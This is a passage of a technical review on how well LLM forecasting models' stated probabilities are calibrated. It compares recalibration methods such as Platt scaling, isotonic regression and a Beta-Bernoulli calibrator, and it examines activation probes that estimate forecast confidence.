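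The stated probabilities are still informative. Their Brier score is 0.190, better than the score of about 0.233 that the model would get by stating 0.37, roughly its overall accuracy, for every answer. Their AUROC is about 0.76, so a correct forecast usually has a higher stated probability than an incorrect one.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the overconfidence depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. They ran each question ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, for a total of 29,600 responses. Up to a temperature of about 1.6, accuracy stayed within a point of 37% and the average stated probability stayed near 50%. ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 across all ten temperatures. At 2.0, the model produced some malformed output and accuracy fell to 33%.

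At a temperature of 0.2, 66% of a question's rollouts gave its most common answer, compared with only 30% at 2.0. Accuracy barely changed over most of this range, so a calibrated model's average stated probability should barely have changed either, even as its answers became more varied. The miscalibration is the constant gap between the average stated probability of 50% and the accuracy of 37%. Much of that gap comes from rollouts that state a probability above 0.9. At the four temperatures that Sarfati and colleagues plot, these make up about 22% of rollouts, and only about 72% of them are right, which adds roughly 0.05 to the ECE.

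### Two ECE figures for nearly the same questions

The sweep gave a higher ECE than the main test's 0.093, possibly because the prompts differed. For the sweep, Sarfati and colleagues used their unreleased version of the dataset, which has about half as much article text per question. Temperature doesn't explain the gap, since the main test used a temperature of 1.0 and the sweep's ECE was 0.118 at 0.8 and 0.122 at 1.2. The questions don't explain it either, since the sweep used 296 of the same 302.

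The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy, so the shorter prompts are only the most likely cause. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between the average stated probability and overall accuracy, so EF-8B overstated its accuracy by at most 9.3 points on average in the main test. In the sweep, its stated probability averaged about 50% and its accuracy was about 37%, a gap of about 13 points. The model was therefore more overconfident overall with the shorter prompts, and the higher ECE isn't just an effect of how the forecasts fell into bins. A model that received less evidence without lowering its confidence to match would produce this pattern.

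The sports questions fit this explanation poorly, though they don't rule it out, because they differ from news questions in other ways too. Their prompts contain hardly any retrieved text, about 610 tokens on average compared with 2,900 in the main test, yet the ECE is 0.089. The stated probabilities were much worse on the additional Al Jazeera questions, with an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.587, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. An unfamiliar outlet can't be the whole reason, because the main test set already draws on Al Jazeera's reporting from May to August 2025. The additional questions concern later events.

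### Tests by outsiders

Dai and colleagues put yes-or-no questions to OpenForecaster-8B, Future-as-Label-32B and the Qwen3 models they were trained from. The 1,614 questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket and resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training data ended. OpenForecaster-8B had an ECE of 0.084, about half its base model's 0.164. Future-as-Label-32B had an ECE of 0.046, compared with 0.111 for its base. Ranking, measured by AUROC, improved much less, from 0.633 to 0.663 for the smaller model and from 0.661 to 0.677 for the larger one.

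These gains look smaller when compared with a forecaster that gives every question the same probability. Dai and colleagues note that 83% of the test events resolved "No". Stating 0.17 for every question would therefore give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141. OpenForecaster-8B did worse, at 0.157, and Future-as-Label-32B did barely better, at 0.137. A forecaster wouldn't know the exact base rate in advance, but could estimate it well from past questions on the same platforms. Much of the improvement in calibration could therefore come from learning that most questions resolve "No".

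On Kalshi, OpenForecaster-8B remained slightly better calibrated than its base, with a calibration error of 0.093 compared with 0.116. Future-as-Label-32B was clearly worse calibrated than its base, at 0.159 compared with 0.097, and its Brier score of 0.258 is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5.

### What the developers found

Turtel and colleagues had earlier measured an ECE of 0.218 for the same base model, Qwen3-32B, on 293 Metaculus questions, twice what Dai and colleagues later found on their own selection of questions. Training reduced the ECE to 0.104 on the Metaculus questions, and from 0.173 to 0.060 on 500 automatically generated questions. Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model seven times as large, had an ECE of 0.191 on the Metaculus questions and 0.170 on the generated ones, so size alone did little for calibration.

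Chandak and colleagues report that OpenForecaster-8B became better calibrated on the 302 open-ended questions that Sarfati and colleagues later used for EF-8B. They also trained the base model to imitate the reasoning of a larger model, Grok-3-Mini, on 10,000 questions before applying the same reinforcement learning. This version was nearly perfectly calibrated and more accurate than OpenForecaster-8B, but it scored slightly lower on their version of the Brier rule. That can happen when a model's probabilities match its success rates on average but separate correct answers from incorrect ones less sharply.

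The training also improved calibration on questions that aren't about the future. Chandak and colleagues tested the model without retrieved articles on SimpleQA (short factual questions), MMLU-Pro (exam-style problems) and GPQA-Diamond (exam-style problems in graduate-level science), and calibration improved on all three. The uncertainty in such questions comes entirely from gaps in the model's knowledge, so the model must have learned more than how often news events turn out one way or another. Chandak and colleagues suggest using the stated probabilities to replace an answer with "I do not know" when its probability is below 0.1.

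The model's forecasts on questions that resolve as late as 2028 were also checked for consistency with each other. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, and the probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either. Violations fell by 15% on a measure of how much a trader could gain by exploiting the contradictions, and by 4% on a second, statistical measure. The paper's main text gives 44% and 19%, but its detailed results don't support those figures. Forecasts of negations became less consistent, with violations up 46% on the trading measure. Consistency is also a weaker property than calibration, since a forecaster's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

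### General-purpose models and human crowds

Several general-purpose models have lower ECEs than any in the table above. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) presents Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on live Kalshi events. On 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.041, GPT-5 0.042 and Grok-4 0.043, while the market's prices had an ECE of 0.069. Weaker models in the ranking of 23 had ECEs between 0.06 and 0.2.

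However, the benchmark's design makes a low ECE easier to reach. Every model receives recent news and the current market prices, so it can gain some of the market's calibration by staying close to the price. Each event also contains 53 yes-or-no markets on average, such as one for each team that might win a championship. Most of those teams have almost no chance, so forecasts near zero for them are almost sure to look calibrated. Yang and colleagues average the Brier score within each event first, but their definition of ECE pools all the markets, so events with many markets affect it more. About three quarters of the events are sports, although the researchers found similar results after giving other subjects more weight.

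Dai and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4, and its ECE was 0.104, two and a half times as high. Their questions came from other platforms, and they describe their input as the question and its resolution criteria, with no market price. An ECE depends on the prompt and the questions as well as the model, so comparing figures across benchmarks is risky.

By ECE, Future-as-Label-32B was better calibrated than the human crowd in that test (0.046 against 0.055). But the crowd was far better at telling which events would happen, with an AUROC of 0.958 and a Brier score of 0.061 against the model's 0.137. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because the crowd's figures include forecasts and prices from the whole period a question was open and can reflect news the models never received.

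ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, ranks language models and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) by a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, gives the standings from the winter of 2025–26. The superforecasters were first, 0.017 ahead of two systems tied for second: a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20, which scored 0.102, and an entry from the company Cassi that combined OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The post gives no figures for calibration error, and newer models have come out since.

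Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that it doesn't recalibrate its forecasts because current models already produce broadly well-calibrated ones, but the claim is reported without figures. Cassi's best entry does use another kind of correction, in which a language model reviews any forecast that differs strongly from the market price and may adjust it. This step improves the Brier score by nearly 0.01.

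Other researchers still find overconfidence worth correcting. Dai and colleagues cite several studies that found it in prompted models, including KalshiBench, Nel's 2025 benchmark. They also cite two recent forecasting systems that include a calibration step. In their own test, a simple correction reduced Claude Sonnet 4's ECE from 0.104 to 0.034. Sonnet 4 is older than some of the models in Cassi's system and was given less information, so each finding may be right for its own setting.

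### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Recalibration adjusts a model's stated probabilities using a rule fitted on resolved questions, without changing the model itself. Dai and colleagues fitted their rules on 1,917 questions that resolved between April and July 2025 and tested them on 1,614 that resolved later.

Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, $A$ and $B$:

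$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Ap+B)}}$$

The fitting procedure picks the $A$ and $B$ that make the observed outcomes most likely. With $A = 3$ and $B = -2.5$, for example, a forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.27 and a forecast of 1 becomes 0.62. Two numbers can be estimated from fairly few questions, but they can't describe every kind of error, because the log-odds of the corrected forecast have to follow a straight line in $p$, $Ap+B$. Suppose EF-8B's forecasts of 0.2 are accurate, while those of 0.75 should be 0.44 and those of 0.93 should be 0.70. The line would have to be about three times as steep between 0.75 and 0.93 as between 0.2 and 0.75, so Platt scaling could only approximate these corrections.

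Isotonic regression can fit a recalibration curve of any shape that never decreases. Suppose a model makes a hundred forecasts each at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and they come true 35%, 31% and 50% of the time. The 0.7 forecasts come true less often than the 0.6 forecasts, so the method pools the two groups and maps both to 0.33, while it maps 0.8 to 0.50. The resulting step function minimizes squared error on the questions used for fitting. It can follow EF-8B's pattern closely, but with few questions it also fits chance fluctuations.

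For OpenForecaster-8B, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.084 to 0.059, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.044. Future-as-Label-32B was better calibrated to begin with. Platt scaling raised its ECE from 0.046 to 0.061, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.037. Both methods also reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B, which had no forecasting training. Isotonic regression lowered it from 0.164 to 0.054, below OpenForecaster-8B's uncorrected 0.084. If calibration on familiar questions were the only goal, applying isotonic regression to the base model would take much less compute than reinforcement learning.

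Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression makes the model better at distinguishing events that happen from those that don't. OpenForecaster-8B's AUROC was 0.663 before recalibration, 0.663 after Platt scaling and 0.665 after isotonic regression. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it gives some different forecasts the same value. It also improved the Brier score from 0.157 to 0.139, which is about the score from forecasting 0.17 for every question.

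### Averaging several samples

A model can also answer the same question several times and average the probabilities. This reduces random variation and often improves the ranking. With ten samples per question, Dai and colleagues raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC from 0.661 to 0.700, a larger gain than the same model got from forecasting training. Its ECE fell only from 0.111 to 0.097.

Calibration improves less because averaging doesn't remove an error that the samples share. If every sample overstates the chance by ten points, so does their average. For Llama-3.1-8B, averaging raised the ECE from 0.140 to 0.153. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of seven forecasts from Qwen3-32B, the error also rose slightly, from 0.218 to 0.229 on Metaculus and from 0.173 to 0.186 on the generated questions.

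On open-ended questions, ten rollouts may name several different people. Averaging the probabilities from all ten then combines estimates for different events, unless one groups the rollouts by answer first.

Reading the probability from the model's next-word predictions doesn't avoid overconfidence either. Dai and colleagues asked six Qwen and Llama models for a "Yes" or "No" and used the relative probability of the two words as the forecast. This raised Qwen3-32B's ECE to 0.230. By the time the model answers, its reasoning has usually settled on one answer.

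### The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator

Platt scaling and isotonic regression apply the same correction to every forecast of 0.7, whether it concerns an election or a company's earnings. Dai and colleagues propose a correction that also depends on the question. Their Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with an added output layer. It takes the text of the question and another model's forecast, and returns a weighted mixture of five Beta distributions over the event's probability. The mixture's mean is the corrected forecast, and its variance indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

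Training uses two signals. One is the outcome. If an event's probability $p$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then the chance that the event happens is

$$P(y=1)=\int_0^1 p\,\text{Beta}(p;\alpha,\beta)\,dp=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

which is just the mean, so outcomes alone can't determine the width. For that, Dai and colleagues use human forecasts, and penalize the calibrator when its distribution differs from theirs. Metaculus provides the spread of its users' forecasts. For Polymarket they substitute the spread of prices over time, which measures how much opinion moved rather than how much people disagreed.

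In a simulation with 30,000 invented questions, training on outcomes alone produced Beta(1.4, 0.4) where the true distribution was Beta(50, 10). The mean was roughly right, but the shape was completely different. Adding simulated human forecasts produced Beta(44.8, 9.1), which is much closer. The setup favors adding these forecasts, because the simulated humans drew them from the true distribution.

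On the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, the calibrator reduced OpenForecaster-8B's ECE from 0.084 to 0.051. Isotonic regression did slightly better, at 0.044, but the difference means little because the calibrator's ECE typically varied by 0.01 or more between training runs in the main experiments. The calibrator also improved the ranking score from 0.663 to 0.690, which the simpler methods can't do. Human forecasts helped improve rankings for all seven general-purpose models, but their effect on ECE was mixed.

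The ranking improves because the calibrator uses the question itself, so it acts as a second forecaster as much as a correction. When Dai and colleagues withheld the other model's forecast, the calibrator still reached a Brier score of 0.140 and an ECE of 0.060, both better than OpenForecaster-8B's uncorrected figures. It had a billion parameters and saw only the question, so it had presumably learned which kinds of question tend to resolve "Yes". A good initial forecast still helped, and with Claude Sonnet 4's the Brier score was 0.126. Adding the other model's written reasoning made almost no difference.

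Its variance is also a useful measure of uncertainty, because forecasts with a higher variance had larger errors on average. When Dai and colleagues asked the models how confident they were in their forecasts, the answers had no such clear relation to the errors.

### When the questions change

A correction fitted on one source of questions can worsen calibration on another. Dai and colleagues applied theirs to the 3,208 Kalshi questions without refitting it. The table shows the ECE before and after.

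| | Qwen3-8B, Metaculus and Polymarket | Qwen3-8B, Kalshi | Qwen3-32B, Metaculus and Polymarket | Qwen3-32B, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.164 | 0.116 | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.094 | 0.146 | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.054 | 0.152 | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.046 | 0.059 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved both models on the original platforms but made both worse on Kalshi. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator improved both models in both settings.

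A difference in base rates probably explains much of this. Dai and colleagues don't give the share of Kalshi questions that resolved "No", but it can be roughly estimated from their accuracy figures. Rounded to yes or no, the corrected forecasts are right about 82% of the time on the original platforms, close to what answering "No" every time would achieve. On Kalshi they are right about 60% of the time. If they still mostly lean toward "No" there, around 40% of the Kalshi events happened, compared with 17% in the original test. A rule that lowers forecasts toward 17% would leave them far too low on Kalshi. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator was also trained on questions from the original platforms, but it can treat a question about a share price differently from one about a resignation. More than half of the Kalshi questions are about finance, while most of its training questions are about politics.

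Reinforcement learning may have built a similar downward adjustment into Future-as-Label-32B's weights, since its ECE on Kalshi, 0.159, is close to those of the corrected base models. Dai and colleagues didn't test this, and they didn't try the corrections on either forecasting-tuned model's Kalshi forecasts. Anyone recalibrating a forecaster should fit the rule on resolved questions of the kind the forecaster will face, and check it again when the kind of question changes.

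### Leaks, small samples and bins

Leaked answers can make a forecaster look better calibrated than it is. If an article in the prompt reports the outcome, the model can assign 0.95 to the correct answer, and enough such cases will hide overconfidence in the forecasts it makes without leaked answers. Search engine date cutoffs don't prevent this, because publishers update old articles and later events can affect search rankings. Chandak and colleagues therefore searched only fixed monthly snapshots of the news.

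News outlets also report some events late, so an outcome may have been public well before the article the question was based on appeared. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to look for the earliest date each answer was known, and kept only the 64% of questions that had resolved after the start of May 2025. Sarfati and colleagues found no questions shared between the same dataset's training and test sets, though their check could have missed questions about the same event in different words.

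Small samples push ECE upward, because ECE counts every gap as an error, including those due to chance. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the expected value is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}]\approx 0.8\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\sqrt{\frac{q_b(1-q_b)}{n_b}}$$

where $q_b$ is the true success rate in bin $b$. With forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, this gives about 0.06 for 293 questions, 0.045 for 500 and 0.025 for 1,614. Future-as-Label-32B's 0.060 on 500 generated questions is thus not far above what perfect calibration would produce, and its 0.104 on 293 Metaculus questions probably overstates the real error. The allowance is smaller when forecasts crowd into a few bins.

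Repeated rollouts on the same question add less information than the same number of forecasts on different questions. If EF-8B's 3,020 rollouts were independent, a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.02. If all ten rollouts on each question always agreed, there would in effect be only 302 forecasts, and a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.06. The correct baseline is between these two values, so EF-8B's measured score of 0.093 is evidence of miscalibration, but its second decimal place is not very reliable. Sarfati and colleagues therefore generally calculate their confidence intervals by resampling whole questions rather than single rollouts.

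Errors that cancel within a bin matter most on sets like the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, where most events don't happen and a sensible forecaster gives many low probabilities. Suppose half of a model's forecasts are 2% for events that happen 8% of the time, and the other half are 9% for events that happen 3% of the time. All of them fall into the lowest of ten equal-width bins, where the average forecast and the average outcome are both 5.5%. The ECE is therefore zero, even though the model gives higher probabilities to the less likely events.

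## How is a confidence estimate read from a model's activations?

A probe estimates confidence from the model's activations. Platt scaling and isotonic regression instead adjust the probability the model has written, so they can't add information that this number lacks. Probing leaves the model's weights fixed and takes little extra computation, because the model produces the activations anyway.

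### From activations to a probability

Sarfati and colleagues began with one EF-8B rollout for each OpenForesight training question. A language model judged each answer, and the rollout was labeled $y = 1$ if the answer was correct and $y = 0$ if it was incorrect. They then ran the frozen EF-8B on the prompt and all or part of the reasoning trace, and recorded the activations at one layer. These activations form a table $X$ with $N$ rows, one per token, and $D$ columns, one for each number in a token's activation vector. In EF-8B $D$ is 4,096, so the table for a prompt and trace totaling 4,000 tokens has about 16 million entries.

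Rollouts differ in length, so a pooling function $\phi$ condenses the table into a fixed number of values. A linear readout multiplies each value by a learned weight $W$ and adds a constant $b$, and the sigmoid function turns the resulting score $z$ into a probability:

$$z=\langle W,\phi(X)\rangle+b,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels:

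$$\mathcal{L}=-\bigl[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

An estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the forecast was right and 2.30 if it was wrong. Sarfati and colleagues held back a tenth of the training questions and kept the version of each probe with the lowest loss on that tenth.

### Three ways to pool the tokens

Mean pooling averages the rows of the table:

$$\phi_{\text{mean}}(X)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i$$

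*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes mean pooling as scoring every token and averaging the scores. With a linear readout, this gives the same result as averaging the activations first and then scoring the average. Mean pooling captures what is common across a response but dilutes anything rare. For example, a feature with the value 1 on a single token out of 4,000 adds 0.00025 to the average.

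Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on a learned query vector $q$:

$$\phi_{\text{attn}}(X)=\sum_i a_i x_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\cdot q}}$$

Tokens whose vectors point in the direction of $q$ get most of the weight, so one decisive sentence can outweigh thousands of routine ones. But the weights add up to 1, so an attention probe that concentrates on a few tokens loses most of the information in the others.

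Covariance pooling records which features are large on the same token. Dooms, Wang and Pearce introduced it in Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (2026) for models of DNA sequences:

$$\phi_{\text{cov}}(X)=\frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top(XR)$$

The full table of products between 4,096 features would have almost 17 million entries. To make the table smaller, the learned matrices $L$ and $R$ first reduce each vector to $k$ numbers. EF-8B's probes use $k = 64$, so their table is 64 by 64.

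A two-token example shows the difference. Suppose the first feature is large where the text mentions the person the model will name, and the second is large where the text describes an official decision. (Real activations rarely have such clear meanings.) In response A, one token has both features, as it might in a sentence about Svyrydenko's nomination. In response B, different tokens have the two features because the decision concerns someone else.

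| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| First token | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Second token | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Mean pooling | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Attention pooling with $q=(2,2)$ | (0.98, 0.98) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Covariance pooling, product of the two features | 0.5 | 0 |

A mean probe must give both responses the same probability. If a covariance probe's readout has a weight of 4 on the product of the two features and a constant of −1, the responses score 1 and −1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Attention pooling also distinguishes the responses here, because the token with both features gets nearly all the attention weight.

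Covariance pooling also loses some information. Reversing the sign of every activation leaves all the products unchanged. None of the three methods records token order, except to the extent that each token's vector already reflects the text before it. A true covariance would subtract the mean first, and Goodfire concedes that "second-order pooling" would be a more precise name. In Goodfire's small-scale tests, the method raised the share of variance explained in genomic measurements by 52.9% over mean pooling, which is encouraging but is weak evidence of how well it would work on English prose.

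The three kinds of probe also differ greatly in size. For EF-8B, a mean probe has 4,097 parameters, an attention probe has 8,193, and a covariance probe has about 528,000. The covariance probe has about eleven times as many parameters as there are training rollouts, so it could easily memorize chance patterns in the training set.

### Why the output resembles a frequency

Cross-entropy is the log score with its sign reversed, so training a probe on it rewards matching the true frequency, just as training a forecaster on the log score does. Suppose a probe can't distinguish between the rollouts in a group, and 30% of them are correct. It must give them all the same probability. An estimate of 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.61 per rollout, while 0.6 gives 0.79.

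An actual probe meets this ideal only partly. Once training has reached the minimum, the constant $b$ makes the average estimate equal the overall success rate on the training rollouts. The two may still differ within a given range of estimates, because a linear readout may not have the right shape. A probe with many parameters can also lower its training loss by pushing estimates for individual rollouts toward 0 or 1, which makes it overconfident on new ones. Choosing the version with the lowest loss on held-back questions limits this, and Sarfati and colleagues credit that step for probabilities that need no further correction. But their attention probes, selected in the same way, remained persistently overconfident, so this training method doesn't guarantee calibration even on familiar questions.

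There is even less reason to expect the probe's estimates to be calibrated on unfamiliar questions. The probe has learned how often EF-8B was right on the training questions when its activations followed a given pattern. If EF-8B was right 60% of the time with that pattern but is right only 35% of the time with a similar pattern on questions from another news outlet, the probe will still estimate 0.6. Eternis had also trained EF-8B itself on the training questions, so the model may be right more often on them than on new ones, which would make the probe's estimates too high for new questions. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, found a mild version of this problem in a different task. Their probes predicted the spread of the numbers that Llama-2-7B would generate as the next value in a time series,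 before it generated any. The intervals were well calibrated on familiar data and somewhat less so on new datasets.

### Where in EF-8B the signal lies

Sarfati and colleagues trained 756 probes, one for each combination of EF-8B's 36 layers, three pooling methods and seven reading positions. The first position is the tag that opens the reasoning, so a probe there pools only the prompt. The next five come after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the rollout, and the last is the tag that closes the reasoning. They tested every probe on ten rollouts for each of the 302 test questions.

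Probes at the middle-to-late layers, from about 18 to 24, were best at ranking correct forecasts above incorrect ones. Attention and covariance probes ranked forecasts about equally well, but the covariance probes were much better calibrated. The researchers chose the covariance probe at layer 21, applied at the end of the reasoning, for their main comparison with EF-8B's stated probabilities.

How much the reasoning adds is less clear. According to the main text, probes at the end of the prompt already reach an AUROC of about 0.76. According to the appendix, ranking improves as the reasoning proceeds for all three pooling methods, and the best covariance probe is at layer 21 at the very end, but its AUROC is 0.756. Both statements can be true only if the reasoning helps weaker probes and adds almost nothing to the best ones. With 302 questions, an AUROC near 0.76 has a standard error of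 up to about 0.03, so the test could miss a small gain. Most of the information usable for predicting whether EF-8B will be right is available before it starts reasoning, but this doesn't show whether the answer itself is settled by then.

The choice of probe is another weakness. In the appendix, the researchers justify it with the grid of results on the test questions, which the main comparison also uses. Picking the best of many probes on a test set overstates how well that probe performs. The effect is probably small here, since neighbouring layers give similar results, but choosing on the 207 validation questions would have avoided it. The researchers did use validation data to select probes for the GLM models, two general-purpose models that they also probed.

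### Earlier correctness probes

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues tested a probe that used a model's activations to predict its chance of answering correctly. They used proprietary models and released no code. A year later, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to detect whether a finished sentence was false. Orgad and colleagues examined the tokens that make up the answer in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025). They reported that models sometimes encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one, according to Villuri, Shaik and Doboli's *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026).

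Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took activations at the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything. Their probe is simpler than any of EF-8B's. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new question's score is how far its activations lie along it. The score isn't passed through a sigmoid, so it can rank questions but doesn't give a probability.

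They found the direction on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to other subjects. The table shows the range of AUROCs across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The text classifier is trained on the same trivia questions but receives only an embedding, which is a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of the question's wording.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
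|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The probe beat stated confidence for every model on the four factual sets. Stated confidence was a weak baseline, since several models' stated confidence ranked their answers no better than chance. Forecasting training, by contrast, has given EF-8B a stated probability with an AUROC of about 0.76. No method did well on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent success at recalling facts differently from success at reasoning. Alternatively, the outcome of a multi-step calculation may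 depend on steps the model hasn't yet taken when it finishes reading the question.

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, even though it had no access to their activations. Outside TriviaQA and GSM8K, the probe did better in every case except for one model on the medal questions. Much of what a probe detects on familiar questions may therefore be visible in their wording, and the activations add most when the subject changes.

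### What a probe may be measuring instead

A probe can score well by recognizing hard questions. If EF-8B usually gets court venues right and film awards wrong, a classifier that detects only the topic will rank its forecasts quite well without using anything specific to an individual forecast. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a test mixes easy older questions with questions about events after the training cutoff. The labels "correct" and "before the cutoff" are then nearly the same, so a probe can score well just by detecting a mention of 2025. The paper's remedy is to train a second classifier on the question's year, subject, length and keywords, and to credit the probe only with what it adds to that classifier's predictions.

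The gain from using activations can be modest. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, and found that activations raised AUROC by about 0.05 over a baseline that included features of the question.

Another remedy is to compare attempts at the same question, which holds difficulty fixed. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the usual AUROC into two parts:

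$$\text{AUROC}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both attempts answer the same question. Any score that depends only on the question is equal for both attempts in such a pair, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Bulut tested this on a public collection of mathematics solutions by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 256 attempts at each problem. A probe on the first four tokens of the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.849 over all attempts, close to a published result. Among attempts at the same problem, it scored 0.496, which is about chance. A probe trained to find differences between those attempts peaked at only 0.556, and most of its signal came from three problems. The work covers small models and mathematics, and it examines early reasoning, so it doesn't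 rule out a stronger signal near the end of a trace.

The formula applies directly to EF-8B. With ten rollouts on each of 302 questions, at most 7,550 of the about 2.1 million correct–incorrect pairs can come from the same question. Going from random to perfect ranking on those pairs would raise the overall AUROC by less than 0.002, so an AUROC of 0.756 can't show whether the probe distinguishes a good forecast from a bad one on the same question. The probe can't do so at the first reading position, because all ten rollouts share the same prompt and get the same estimate. Sarfati and colleagues have the rollouts to make the comparison at later positions, but they report neither that comparison nor a text-only baseline for EF-8B.

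Another worry is that the probe itself learns the task, using the activations only to identify each input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang tested for this by assigning each word a fixed random label and training a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can score well only by memorizing them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one, and found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

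Researchers usually test correctness probes by shuffling the labels across rollouts. Sarfati and colleagues did this for the GLM models and for mathematics, and the probes fell to chance, but they report no such control for EF-8B. A score above chance after shuffling would expose a leak between training and test data. But shuffling also breaks the link between difficulty and correctness, so a probe that detects only difficulty would fall to chance too, and the control can't rule this out.

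*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter version of this control. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a reasoning trace will correct an answer given without reasoning. Activations from some positions in the trace succeed more often than others, so the paper shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes still beat the controls by more than 0.26 in AUROC on average. The equivalent for forecasting would shuffle labels only among rollouts on the same question. EF-8B's probes couldn't be tested this way as trained, because their training data contain only one rollout per question.

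Even a signal about the particular answer may not require access to the activations. Villuri and colleagues asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. It answered "yes" every time, although half were false. A probe separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.89 without a probe. When models wrote free-form answers, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat the probes on new data. Rough correctness labels also created a signal unrelated to correctness, which is a risk for any probe trained on another model's grading. EF-8B's chosen probe covers the whole reasoning trace, which can already contain a draft of the answer and its probability.

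A probe that measures only difficulty can still help someone decide which forecasts to act on, because it shows which questions are hard for the model. But it can't help them choose between two rollouts that give different prime ministers as the answer to the same question, and its success wouldn't be evidence that the model holds a private judgement about its answer.

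## Is the probe's estimate better than the probability the model states?

The covariance probe at layer 21 of EF-8B has about half the calibration error of the model's stated probability, but it is no better at distinguishing correct forecasts from incorrect ones. Sarfati and colleagues scored both on the same 3,020 rollouts from the 302 test questions. They also compared the two on questions from other sources, and tested probes on two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

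| Model and questions | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B, test questions | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| EF-8B, Sky Sports | 0.089 | 0.064 | – | – |
| EF-8B, Al Jazeera | 0.178 | 0.140 | 0.587 | – |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, test questions | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, test questions | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

### What the probe corrects in EF-8B

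EF-8B's stated probabilities are overconfident above 0.5, even though its prompt explains the Brier penalty with an example and tells the model to maximize its score. The probe's estimates stay close to the observed success rates across the whole range. Its ECE of 0.044 is within the 0.02 to 0.06 expected of a perfectly calibrated forecaster on this test. The ECE would probably be slightly higher on new questions, because Sarfati and colleagues chose this probe using results on the same questions.

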